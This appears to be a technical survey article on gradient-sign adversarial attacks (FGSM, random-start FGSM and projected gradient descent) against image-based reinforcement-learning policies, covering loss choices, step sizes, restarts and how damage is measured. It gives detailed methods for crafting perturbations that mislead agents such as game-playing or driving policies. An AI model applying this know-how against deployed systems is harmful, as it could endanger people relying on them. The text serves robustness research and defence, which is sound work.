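# Gradient-sign attacks on image-based policies: one step, random restarts and projected gradient descent

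## How small pixel changes mislead a policy that sees images

An image-based policy is a neural network that takes in images, such as video game frames or the view from a robot's camera, and outputs an action. Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error on a reward signal, has produced such policies for Atari games, driving and robot manipulation. As with image classifiers, pixel changes too small for a person to notice can alter a policy's output. A gradient-sign attack uses the network itself to compute such a change. It takes the gradient of a loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign of each entry, and shifts each pixel slightly in the direction of its sign. The attack may do this once, once from each of many random starting points, or many times in small steps.

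The method came from work on classifiers. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied it to trained game-playing agents. By their own account, they were the first to study such interference with an agent at test time. In one of their examples, an agent playing Pong picks a good move on the original screen but misses the ball and loses the point on the altered one. The two screens are identical once rounded to ordinary 8-bit brightness values.

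### What the attacker may do

Huang and colleagues convert the last four screens to brightness values, shrink each to 84 × 84 pixels and rescale the values to run from 0 to 1. The agent's network therefore receives 28,224 numbers at each time step, a small input by the standards of modern vision systems. Depending on the training algorithm, the network outputs either a probability or a Q-value for each action. A Q-value estimates the total future reward from taking that action now. A deep Q-network (DQN) agent outputs Q-values and takes the action with the highest one.

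The attacker alters the image before it reaches the network. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and can compute any gradient. Huang and colleagues also tried a black-box setting, in which the attacker computes the gradient on a separately trained policy and uses the resulting perturbation against the target policy. This often worked, but did less damage. The attacker cannot directly change the weights, the game or the chosen action, and can change each pixel by at most a budget ε. All images within that limit form a box around the clean image, here called the budget box. At a corner of the box, every pixel has changed by exactly +ε or −ε. An 8-bit image has 256 brightness levels, so papers usually give ε in units of 1/255, and 5/255 means five grey levels.

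*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. At time t the environment is in a true state s. The adversary replaces the agent's observation with ν(s), chosen from a permitted set of neighbours of s, and the agent chooses its action based on ν(s). The environment then transitions from s, not ν(s). In Pong, for example, the attack changes the picture but not the ball's position. The adversary can therefore cause harm only through the agent's own actions, unlike in other robustness problems in reinforcement learning, where an adversary might alter the mass of a robot's limb or play as an opponent inside the game.

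### Why the attack keeps only the sign

Suppose first that the function under attack is linear, g(x) = w·x, with one weight per pixel. Adding a perturbation δ changes the output by the sum of the terms wᵢδᵢ. Each term involves only one pixel, so the attacker can choose each pixel's change separately. If no pixel can change by more than ε, the output rises most when the attacker adds ε where the weight is positive and subtracts ε where it is negative. This perturbation is ε·sign(w), and it raises the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

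The gradient-sign attack ignores the size of the weights and changes unimportant pixels as much as important ones, because the limit applies to each pixel separately and allowance left unused on one pixel cannot go to another. Huang and colleagues also consider a limit on the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, for which the best change is proportional to the gradient. If the limit applies to the sum of all the changes, it is best to change a few high-impact pixels by large amounts. In Pong, the attack with this last limit added a fake ball below the real one.

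The sign perturbation has a large effect because it combines small changes to many pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who introduced the method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), point out that if a linear function has n weights of average magnitude m, changing each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by εmn. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. For an Atari agent with 28,224 inputs and a budget of one grey level, εmn is about 111m, or 111 times the effect of changing one pixel of average weight from black to white. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because its contributions mostly cancel, and its expected effect on a linear function is zero. If all the weights had equal magnitude, random changes of ±ε would typically move the output by εm√n, which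 is 168 times less in this case. An agent that tolerates sensor noise may therefore still be easy to attack.

A neural network is not linear, but close to a given image a first-order approximation may serve. If J is the loss that the attacker wants to raise, then J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + δ·∇J(x), and the argument above gives

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x)).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). For logistic regression it is exact, meaning that no other perturbation in the box raises the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25. For deep networks FGSM is an approximation. Huang and colleagues say it succeeds because deep models often learn piecewise linear functions with surprisingly large pieces.

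The linear explanation is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) presents a method for finding exactly where a network switches from one linear piece to another along a line between two images. Clean images and their FGSM counterparts lay on different pieces, and the network switched more often along the FGSM direction than along random ones. The paper concludes that the linear explanation rests on a false assumption. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) gives it some support. The paper notes that geometric arguments about high-dimensional spaces can show that harmful perturbations are everywhere, but not why a method as crude as FGSM finds them so easily, which approximate linearity would explain. FGSM works often enough to be useful to an attacker, whatever the reason. But its step is optimal for the linearised loss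 and only a good guess for the real one, so an attacker can do better by recomputing the gradient where the loss bends inside the budget box.

### One update rule for the three attacks

All three attacks repeat the same operation. Write δₖ for the perturbation after k steps, α for the step size and L for the attack loss:

$$\delta_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(x+\delta_k))\big)$$

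The clipping is the projection, which moves any pixel outside the budget to the nearest permitted value. A second clip keeps the altered image x + δ within the valid range from 0 to 1. The attacks differ only in their settings.

| Attack | Starting point δ₀ | Step size α | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | zero (the clean image) | ε | 1 |
| Random-start FGSM | random point in the budget box | chosen separately | 1 |
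| PGD | zero or a random point | chosen separately, often smaller than ε | several to many |

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat FGSM and its multi-step version, which they call projected gradient descent (PGD), as better or worse ways to find the highest loss inside the box. The word "descent" confuses newcomers because the attacker increases the loss, which is the same as descending on its negative. Fischer, Stalder and colleagues (2019), in *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wrote PGD for DQN agents as k successive steps of size ε/k. Other papers fix the step size α independently of the number of steps.

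FGSM and PGD can change the same pixel differently. Suppose the budget is five grey levels and a pixel starts at level 100 with a positive gradient. FGSM takes the sign of every pixel's gradient once, at the clean image, so it moves this pixel to 105 and stops. PGD with steps of two levels moves it to 102 and then recomputes the gradient. If the gradient stays positive, PGD moves the pixel to 104 and then to 106, which the projection brings back to 105. But the other pixels also change at each step, which can make this pixel's gradient negative, and PGD then moves the pixel back down.

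Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, used the random start for defence. Adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed inputs, is slow when every input needs a PGD run. They found that for image classifiers, one step from a uniformly random point in the box could replace PGD. Wu and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, used the technique both to train game-playing agents and to attack them, under the name RI-FGSM, for random initialisation. The step size can be chosen freely and determines, among other things, whether the result lands on a corner of the box.

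Because the outcome depends on where the attack starts, an attacker can run it again from a new random point and keep the most damaging result. Each such run is called a restart. Random-start FGSM and PGD both allow restarts, but FGSM from the clean image would give the same result every time. Each step needs one gradient, so for every frame of the episode, a 30-step PGD run needs 30 gradients, and Wu and Vorobeychik's most compute-intensive one-step attack, with 1,000 random starts, needs 1,000.

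### A loss without a right answer

FGSM on a classifier raises the loss on the correct label. A frame of Pong has no correct label. Huang and colleagues substitute the agent's own judgement: they take the action a* that the policy rates highest on the clean frame and treat it as though it were the label. The attack loss is the cross-entropy

$$L(x+\delta) = -\log \pi(a^*\mid x+\delta),$$

where π(a | x) is the probability that the policy gives to action a on image x. Raising this loss makes a* less likely. The choice assumes that the agent plays well. Steering a bad agent away from its favourite move could even help it.

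The formula applies directly to a policy that outputs probabilities, but not to a DQN agent, which always takes the action with the highest Q-value. Written as probabilities, the DQN agent's policy assigns 1 to that action and 0 to the rest. A slight change to one pixel almost never changes which action has the highest Q-value, so the probabilities stay the same. The gradient is therefore zero except on the rare images where two actions tie for the highest Q-value. Because the sign of zero is zero, FGSM would leave the image unchanged.

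Huang and colleagues get round this by passing the Q-values through a softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_a = \frac{e^{Q(x+\delta,\,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(x+\delta,\,b)}}$$

They do so only to craft the perturbation. The agent itself goes on choosing by the hard maximum. Suppose three actions have Q-values of 1.00, 0.95 and 0.90. The hard maximum gives probabilities of 1, 0 and 0, while the softmax gives about 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, and these respond to the slightest change in any Q-value. Differentiating the cross-entropy shows what the attacker then follows:

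$$\nabla L = \sum_a p_a\,\big(\nabla Q_a - \nabla Q_{a^*}\big)$$

Each step lowers the preferred action's Q-value relative to those of the other actions, with most weight on actions whose Q-values are already close to that of the preferred action. Fischer and colleagues use the same softmax, as do Wu and Vorobeychik.

A related problem arises for policies with continuous outputs, such as a robot's joint torques, which have no short list of actions to rank. Zhang and colleagues attack simulated robots, which receive numerical readings rather than images, by making the action distribution on the perturbed input differ as much as possible from the one on the clean input. This difference is at its minimum, zero, when there is no perturbation, so the gradient is zero at the clean input, where FGSM takes its only step. An attack with this loss therefore has to start from another point.

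Making the best action less likely is also a modest aim. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) argue that it need not make the worst action more likely. They observe that an agent, unlike a classifier, has a worst choice, which is the action with the lowest Q-value. Their attack lowers the cross-entropy loss with that action as the target. This relies on the Q-values being close to the truth, which assumes that training went well. Wu and Vorobeychik make the same criticism of the usual loss, which may leave the agent with a near-optimal action. When they craft perturbations for training, they minimise the expected Q-value of the action the agent is fooled into taking. One copy of the network predicts the agent's choice on the altered frame, and another estimates the value of that choice in the true state.

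### What counts as damage

The share of an agent's actions that an attack changes is easy to count, but it is a poor measure of the harm. The equivalent for a classifier, the share of wrong answers, works because each changed answer is a failure.

Many changed actions do no harm, as when moving up now and moving up a moment later both meet the ball. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses this in a defence whose training penalty is small where two actions have similar Q-values, because a different but equally good action "is not a problem". Results from Zhang and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained a DQN agent for the Atari game RoadRunner to keep its top action stable, and could prove for 47.5% of its actions that no perturbation of one grey level would change the choice. The remaining actions might have changed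 under attack, but the lack of proof does not show that they did. The agent averaged 44,732 points under a 10-step PGD attack and 44,638 with no attack, a difference well within the spread between episodes. For a similarly trained Pong agent, they could not prove any action stable, yet it still scored the maximum of 21 under PGD.

Other changes do severe damage because a wrong action alters the next true state, and the agent must then act from there, perhaps in a position it seldom met in training. A wrong turn early in a drive can determine the rest of the route. Sometimes only a few time steps matter. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), an attack on selected time steps in five Atari games reduced the agents' reward as much as an attack on every step, while attacking a quarter as many steps. Two attacks that change the same number of actions may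 therefore have very different effects on reward, from no loss to total loss.

For this reason, Wu and Vorobeychik measure success by a policy's overall reward rather than its accuracy on individual inputs. The reward under attack is usually calculated by letting the agent play whole episodes while the attack perturbs every frame, then averaging the total reward per episode. Huang and colleagues average over ten episodes for each result, Wu and Vorobeychik over 20, and Zhang and colleagues over 50. For robots that either complete a task or fail, the success rate is used instead. Either measure should be reported alongside its value without an attack, since a policy's performance may change little under perturbation simply because the policy is poor. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example, a toy world of three states in which the adversary can disguise any state as any other. The best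 ordinary policy has a value of 100 from every state without an attack and 0 under attack. A policy that acts at random ignores its observations, so the adversary cannot affect it, and it does better under attack than the best ordinary policy.

Minimizing a policy's reward is also harder than increasing its loss. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) defines the optimal adversary as the one under which a given policy earns the lowest possible expected return from every state. FGSM and PGD with the cross-entropy loss instead perturb each frame separately to change the action taken there, without considering what follows. Apart from random variation between sampled episodes, the reward under such an attack is at least as high as under the optimal adversary. A low reward proves that the policy is vulnerable, but a high reward may mean either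 that the policy is robust or only that this attack, with these settings, missed a harmful perturbation.

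## What step size and starting point do to an attack

Besides the number of steps, an attacker has to choose a step size and a starting point, and a poor choice can make the attack miss a harmful perturbation. Researchers who attack game-playing agents took their settings from work on image classifiers, most of it published between 2017 and 2020. That work used MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour images in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in many classes). It measured an attack by robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack, so a lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack.

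### A random step before the gradient step

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, examined ImageNet classifiers trained on one-step attacks. One of them, an Inception v3 network, looked robust because its error rate rose only from 22.0% on clean images to 26.6% under a one-step attack with a budget of 16/256. But plots of its loss around individual images curved sharply close to the clean image, and the gradient there was a poor guide to the loss further away. The gradient pointed in an unhelpful direction but had not vanished. Its average norm was 0.17, compared with 0.10 for an ordinary Inception v3.

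They therefore moved the image a little before computing the gradient. Their attack, R+FGSM, adds +ρ or −ρ to each pixel at random, computes the gradient at the resulting image x′, and spends the rest of the budget on a step along its sign:

$$x' = x + \rho\,\mathrm{sign}(z),\quad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon-\rho)\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x'))$$

R+FGSM's random step and gradient step add up to at most ε, so the result stays in the budget box without projection. However, the random step uses up part of the budget. In the paper's tests, the random step size ρ was ε/2. A pixel then ends up ε from its clean value if its random step agreed with the gradient sign, and returns to its clean value if it disagreed, which happens for about half the pixels. On a linear loss, R+FGSM would increase the loss by half as much as FGSM on average.

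On real networks it did better than the plain one-step attack. The table gives error rates on 10,000 ImageNet images, so higher numbers mean a stronger attack. All three attacks pushed the network towards its lowest-probability class. The last one took two gradient steps of ε/2 from the clean image.

| Network | No attack | One step | Random step, then one step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
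| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, trained on one-step attacks | 22.0% | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, trained on one-step attacks | 19.8% | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The last two attacks differ only in their first move of ε/2, which is random in one and follows the gradient in the other. On the adversarially trained Inception v3, the random move was better, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the network's local gradients were worse than random directions for finding harmful perturbations. On the other three networks, the gradient move was better. Adding the random step also helped on both ordinary networks, even though it halved the distance the average pixel moved in the useful direction.

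The random step does not always strengthen the attack. Mądry and colleagues ran a version of the same attack on CIFAR-10 networks. On an ordinary network, adding the random step lowered accuracy from 32.7% to 25.1%. On a network of the same design trained against PGD, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.3%, so the random step weakened the attack. A pair of smaller networks showed the same pattern. This is probably because training against PGD leaves a smoother loss, so the gradient at the clean image is already reliable, and the distance lost to the random step weakens the attack more than taking the gradient at a new point strengthens it.

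### How far one step moves a pixel

Unlike R+FGSM, random-start FGSM can start anywhere in the budget box and take a step of any size α. If the gradient sign at a pixel is the same wherever the attack starts, we can easily calculate how much of the budget the step uses at that pixel.

Take the sign to be positive. The pixel starts at a displacement u, uniform between −ε and ε, and ends at u + α or at ε, whichever is smaller. Without the projection its mean final displacement would be α, because u averages zero. The projection removes the part of u + α that exceeds ε, which happens when u lies within α of the upper limit. For α up to 2ε, the mean is therefore

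$$\mathbb{E}[\min(\varepsilon,\,u+\alpha)] = \alpha - \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\int_{\varepsilon-\alpha}^{\varepsilon}(u+\alpha-\varepsilon)\,du = \alpha - \frac{\alpha^2}{4\varepsilon}.$$

The same reasoning gives α/(2ε) as the probability that the pixel ends at the limit.

| Step size α | Mean displacement along the gradient sign | Share of pixels at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5ε | 0.44ε | 25% |
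| ε | 0.75ε | 50% |
| 1.25ε | 0.86ε | 62.5% |
| 2ε | ε | 100% |

With a budget of five grey levels and a step of five, for example, a pixel that starts four levels below its clean value ends only one level above it. A pixel that starts two levels above ends at the limit of five. (The calculation ignores the valid pixel range, which stops a black pixel from getting darker or a white one from getting lighter.)

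On a linear loss, random-start FGSM with α = ε increases the loss on average by three quarters as much as FGSM from the clean image, and no step size lets it do better than FGSM. Any advantage from a random start must therefore come from the curvature of the loss. If the gradient at a random point gives a better direction than the gradient at the clean image, the attack can gain more from that direction than it loses by ending closer to the clean image.

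When α is at least 2ε, the step crosses the whole box. Every pixel with a non-zero gradient lands at +ε or −ε wherever it started, so the perturbation lands on a corner. The starting point then affects only where the attack measures the gradient. If the gradient signs are the same at every starting point, every restart yields the same perturbation. If every harmful perturbation lies away from the corners, restarts won't find one.

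### Why large steps failed in training

Wong and colleagues measured the effect of these choices on CIFAR-10 by varying the attack used to train the network. They tested every network with the same demanding attack, PGD with 50 steps of 2/255 and ten restarts, at a budget of 8/255. Their results therefore show which one-step attack is best to train on, but not which does the most damage to a trained network.

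| One-step attack used in training (ε = 8/255) | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| From the clean image, α = 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| From a random point, α = 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| From a random point, α = 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| From a random point, α = 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

In a wider sweep of step sizes from 1/255 to 16/255, robust accuracy rose with the step size up to 10/255 (1.25ε). Above 11/255 it fell to zero because of catastrophic overfitting, in which a network suddenly loses its resistance to PGD while still resisting the one-step attack. Stopping training before the collapse preserved a robust accuracy of 40.38% at a step size of 16/255.

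The two failures in the table, a step of ε from the clean image and a step of 2ε from a random point, both put every pixel with a non-zero gradient at +ε or −ε, so the network never trains on the values in between. With α = 10/255, by the calculation above, more than a third of the pixels stop short of the limit. Wong and colleagues think this variety in perturbation size is what matters, and they have some direct evidence. When they ran PGD, its perturbations tended to lie between the clean value and the limit on a network that had collapsed, but near the limit on one that had not. The start does not have to be random, since reusing the perturbation from the previous batch of images as the starting point gave 42.37%.

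The same explanation applies to R+FGSM, which changes each pixel by −ε, 0 or +ε when ρ = ε/2. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on R+FGSM and got over 90% accuracy against that attack but only 18.0% against a 20-step PGD attack. Wong and colleagues repeated the training with ten random seeds and averaged 34.58% against PGD, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Starting from a uniformly random point in the whole box raised the average to 72.92%. Adding a full-length step raised it to 86.21%, with a standard deviation below one point. A full-length step with the original start did not help.

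A step size that works well in training may be a poor choice for testing, because training benefits from a variety of perturbations, while a test needs only the worst one.

### How far several steps can reach

PGD divides the movement among K steps, and no pixel can travel further than Kα. A pixel that starts at −ε and needs to reach +ε has to travel 2ε. An attack that should be able to reach any corner from any starting point therefore needs

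$$K\alpha \ge 2\varepsilon.$$

An attack that starts from the clean image and takes K steps of size α can change a pixel by the full budget ε only if Kα ≥ ε, the condition that Tramèr and colleagues set for their iterative attacks. This is a minimum, because a pixel moves the full distance Kα only if its gradient sign never changes.

When α = ε/K and the attack starts from the clean image, the setting Fischer and colleagues used against DQN agents, a pixel can move the full distance ε only if all K steps go in the same direction. If no signs change during the run, PGD ends exactly where FGSM does, after K times the computation. If a pixel's sign reverses for m of the K steps, the pixel ends at a distance of ε(1 − 2m/K) in its main direction, which is 0.6ε when two of ten steps are reversed. So this version of PGD can differ from FGSM only by moving some pixels less. This helps where FGSM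 overshoots, but a pixel that moves the wrong way early on can no longer reach the full distance ε in the right direction.

Mądry and colleagues used fixed step sizes and random starting points. On MNIST the budget ε was 0.3 and the step 0.01. On CIFAR-10, with pixels from 0 to 255, ε was 8 and the step 2. The 40-step MNIST attack could move a pixel by at most 0.4, or 1.33ε, and the seven-step attack used to train the CIFAR-10 network could move it by at most 1.75ε. Neither could move a pixel across the full allowed range, which is 2ε wide. On MNIST, one pixel in three starts too far from the limit it is moving toward to reach it in 40 steps, even if the gradient's sign never changes. Their longer tests had enough steps to cross the range, since 100 steps on MNIST add up to 3.33ε and 20 steps on CIFAR-10 add up to 5ε.

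Other papers tied the step to the budget. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) varied the budget from 0.1 to 1.0 and set the step of its 40-step attack to 2ε/40, the smallest that satisfies the condition above. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports that some standard step sizes were too small for PGD to reach the edge of the permitted region, which left the effective budget well below the nominal one. Its own step size comes from treating the successive perturbations as a random walk. If the sign of a pixel's step flipped at random, the pixel would typically travel only α√K in K steps of size α, not Kα, so a 20-step attack would need steps of about 0.22ε to travel ε.

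The best step size depends on more than whether the attack can reach the whole box. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compared six step sizes from ε down to ε/75, each over 150 steps, and kept the best of ten randomly started runs. Even steps of ε/75 add up to 2ε, the full width of the box, but ε/10 was the best on average for a per-pixel budget. With ε/10 an attack can cross the box seven times, so it has steps left to correct early mistakes. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) also allowed more than one crossing, using 20 steps of 0.25ε from a single random start, the same proportions as the 20-step CIFAR-10 test from 2017. It found that the loss stopped rising before the last step.

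A report on a PGD attack needs to give the step size as well as the budget ε and the number of steps. Twenty steps of ε/20 and twenty steps of ε/4 are both "20-step PGD", but from a random start, the attack with the smaller steps cannot reach every corner of the L∞ ball.

### What restarts add

Mądry and colleagues used restarts to test whether PGD misses much higher losses. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images, until the loss stopped rising. The runs ended at many different points, about as far apart as random points in the box, but their final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They inferred that an attack using only gradients is unlikely to find much higher losses than PGD does, though they conceded that isolated higher peaks could exist.

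Restarts can help even when they reach similar losses, because a small difference in loss can change the class assigned to an image. Their PGD-trained MNIST network is an example.

| Attack on the MNIST network (ε = 0.3) | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, one start | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, one start | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
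| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Twenty starts lowered accuracy by a further 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points but took twenty times the computation. Going from 40 steps to 100 lowered it by 1.1 to 1.4 points with two and a half times the computation, though some of that drop may be due to the limited reach of the 40-step version. On ImageNet, restarts barely lowered accuracy. Wong and colleagues measured 43.46% accuracy with one start and 43.43% with ten for a network with a budget of 2/255, and 30.28% and 30.18% for one with a budget of 4/255. How much restarts help an attacker depends on the network and the budget, and the attacker has to try them to find out.

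### A policy with two pixels

A small example shows how the settings interact. Suppose a policy sees two pixels and chooses between two actions. Let a and b be the changes to the pixels in units of the budget, so that ε = 1 and both lie between −1 and 1. The policy prefers its current action by a margin of

$$h = 0.25 - 0.2a - 0.5b + 2\max(0,\,b-0.2),$$

and the attack succeeds when h is negative. The last term is zero until b passes 0.2, like a unit in a neural network that switches on at a threshold. On the clean image h is 0.25. Raising a always lowers the margin. Raising b lowers it up to b = 0.2 and increases it, three times as steeply, after that.

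The margin is negative only in a thin triangle that covers 0.4% of the box. The triangle has its tip at a = 0.75, b = 0.2 and widens towards the edge at a = 1, where b runs from 0.1 to about 0.233. It touches none of the box's four corners.

FGSM uses the gradient at the clean image, where both pixels should go up, and moves to a = 1, b = 1. There h = 0.25 − 0.2 − 0.5 + 1.6 = 1.15, so the attack has made the policy more certain of its action.

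PGD from the clean image with α = 0.1 raises both pixels for two steps. From then on a keeps rising, while b alternates between 0.3 and 0.2, because each step past the threshold reverses the sign. (At exactly 0.2, where the slope is undefined, the calculation uses the slope just below.) The margin therefore zigzags downwards:

| Step | a | b | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
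| 6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| 11 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.10 |

The attack first succeeds at step 8. From step 10 on, the margin alternates between −0.05 and 0.10. An evaluation that uses only the final image would record a success after ten steps and a failure after eleven, so it should keep the best image of the run instead. With the slope just above the threshold, the margin at step 11 would be 0.00, which is still not a success.

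With α = 0.5, the same attack never succeeds. It moves first to a = 0.5, b = 0.5 and then to a = 1, b = 0. After that, a stays at its limit while b jumps between 0 and 0.5, and the margin alternates between 0.05 and 0.40. The harmful values of b lie between 0 and 0.5, and the steps are too long to land on them.

Random starts change these results. The percentages below are exact shares of the box. PGD runs for as many steps as necessary unless the table gives a step count.

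| Attack from a random start | Step size α | Starts that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 0.75 | 5.8% |
| Random-start FGSM | 1 | 3.75% |
| Random-start FGSM | 1.25 | none |
| Random-start FGSM | 2 | none |
| PGD | 0.5 | 26.7% |
| PGD, 21 steps | 0.1 | all |

For α = 1, success requires a starting b between −0.9 and about −0.767, which the step carries into the harmful range. The starting a must be at least 0, or slightly below 0 for some values of b. Together, these conditions give each random start a 3.75% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is 53% with twenty restarts and 98% with a hundred. For α = 2, the attack always lands on a corner, with h = 1.15 or h = 0.55, so restarts don't help. A step of 1.25, which Wong and colleagues found best for training, also always fails here, because even from b = −1 it ends at b = 0.25, just outside the harmful range.

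PGD with α = 0.1 succeeds from almost any start if it takes enough steps, because each step is shorter than the width of the harmful range. A start at a = −1 needs 20 steps to reach a = 1. With only ten steps, the 37.5% of starts with a below −0.25 always fail because they cannot reach the tip of the triangle.

The numbers are chosen to separate the attacks, which would rank differently on other networks. Without the threshold term, FGSM would succeed, with h = −0.45, and random-start FGSM with α = 1 would fail from some starts.

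### Cycles and random step sizes

PGD can also loop on large networks, as it does at α = 0.5 in the two-pixel example. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) reports that PGD with a fixed step size often falls into a cycle when it cannot fool the network. Each step depends only on the current image, so once the attack returns to an earlier perturbation, it repeats the same steps. The cycles often alternate between two points on the surface of the box, where the projection keeps pushing the attack back. The loop in the two-pixel example also lies on an edge of the box, at a = 1.

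To save time, their version of PGD stores a fingerprint of every perturbation and stops when one recurs, since further steps cannot change the outcome. It also stops at the first success, which the standard PGD implementations in Foolbox, CleverHans and ART, three widely used libraries, do not check for during the run. On an undefended ImageNet network, the attack took a median of three steps to succeed, with a step size of ε/4 and a budget of 4/255, but some images on defended networks needed thousands of steps. Stopping at a repeated point reduced the number of PGD computations by up to 96%, depending on the network, without changing the robustness estimate.

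A run that cycles will not succeed, but this doesn't prove that the image is safe, because another start or step size may still work, as the example shows. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) varies the step size within a run. At every step, the attack draws a separate step size for each pixel, uniformly between 0 and 2a, where a is the average step. In the two-pixel example, random steps would eventually carry b into the harmful range, which fixed steps of 0.5 always jump over.

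Chiang and colleagues tested random step sizes on the two networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained against PGD. On CIFAR-10, 20 random steps reduced accuracy to 45.92%, compared with 47.04% for fixed steps. Fixed steps needed ten restarts, and so ten times as many gradients, to reach 45.21%. With 100 steps the two methods were almost level, at 45.20% and 45.29%. On MNIST, random steps kept their advantage, and 100 of them reduced accuracy to 91.68%, while 500 fixed steps reduced it to 91.91%. Part of the CIFAR-10 gain came from comparing against a fixed step size that could be improved, since Chiang and colleagues also found that tuning it strengthened ordinary PGD.

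Elaborate step-size schemes probably add little to a well-chosen fixed step. Doldo and colleagues compared fixed steps with Auto-PGD, which adapts its step size and adds momentum, partly to avoid cycles. They found that Auto-PGD often did no better and sometimes did worse. On ImageNet, fixed-step PGD typically came within one percentage point of a combination of attacks that needs much more computation. The size of the fixed step still matters, as the α = 0.5 example shows, and these comparisons concern classifiers trained to resist attack.

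### Whether the sign is needed

On a linear loss, the sign of the gradient gives the best single step, but that argument does not carry over to PGD, which takes many steps and can correct earlier ones. Mądry and colleagues used the sign for a practical reason, to make the step size α easier to choose. With the sign, α is a number of grey levels. The size of a raw gradient depends on the network and the image, so a step size that suits one image may hardly change another.

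Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, asked why PGD does worse with raw gradients than with signed ones. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained against PGD, limited the change to each pixel to 8/255, and tuned the step size separately for each method. For raw gradients, they had to search step sizes from 1 up to 30,000 or more. After seven steps, the signed attack had changed 86.9% of the pixels by the full 8/255 and reduced accuracy to 43.19%. With raw gradients, only 59.1% of the pixels had reached the limit, many had barely changed, and accuracy was 44.54%.

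They attribute part of the failure to the projection. Each time PGD clips a pixel to the limit, it discards the information about how strongly the gradient had pushed that pixel. Their alternative keeps a hidden perturbation δ that may leave the box, and clips it only to compute the gradient and to produce the final image:

$$\delta_{k+1} = \delta_k + \alpha\,\nabla L\big(x + \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}(\delta_k)\big)$$

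With the new method, a pixel that strong gradients have pushed far beyond the limit stays at the limit until equally strong gradients push it back, whereas in ordinary PGD a single reversed sign moves it away. The new method lowered accuracy to 42.88%, with 70.6% of the pixels at the limit. It was the strongest of the three attacks, although the signed attack moved more pixels to the limit, so an attack's strength does not come from moving every pixel to the limit.

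Yang and colleagues also give a theorem, for a network with one hidden layer, that puts an upper bound on the gain from a step. The bound depends on how far the perturbation moves, so a small movement cannot gain much. They take this as a reason to prefer large movements, and so to use the sign of the gradient, but the theorem does not show that a large movement will gain much.

The method without the sign is only slightly stronger than signed PGD in practice. In 19 comparisons over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks, all with seven steps, it matched signed PGD twice and beat it 17 times, by at most 1.15 percentage points. Signed PGD needs only a step size in grey levels. A badly chosen step size can weaken an attack by much more than 1.15 points.

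## One step against many on undefended Atari agents

The first attacks on game-playing agents used a single gradient step, which was usually enough against undefended agents. It is hard to tell whether PGD is any stronger against them, because few experiments test both attacks on image-based agents, and in some games one step already lowers the score to the minimum.

### FGSM on four games

Huang and colleagues chose FGSM because it takes little computation, and they write that accepting a somewhat lower success rate in return is common in exploratory research. Their results are therefore a lower bound on what an attacker with a given budget could achieve.

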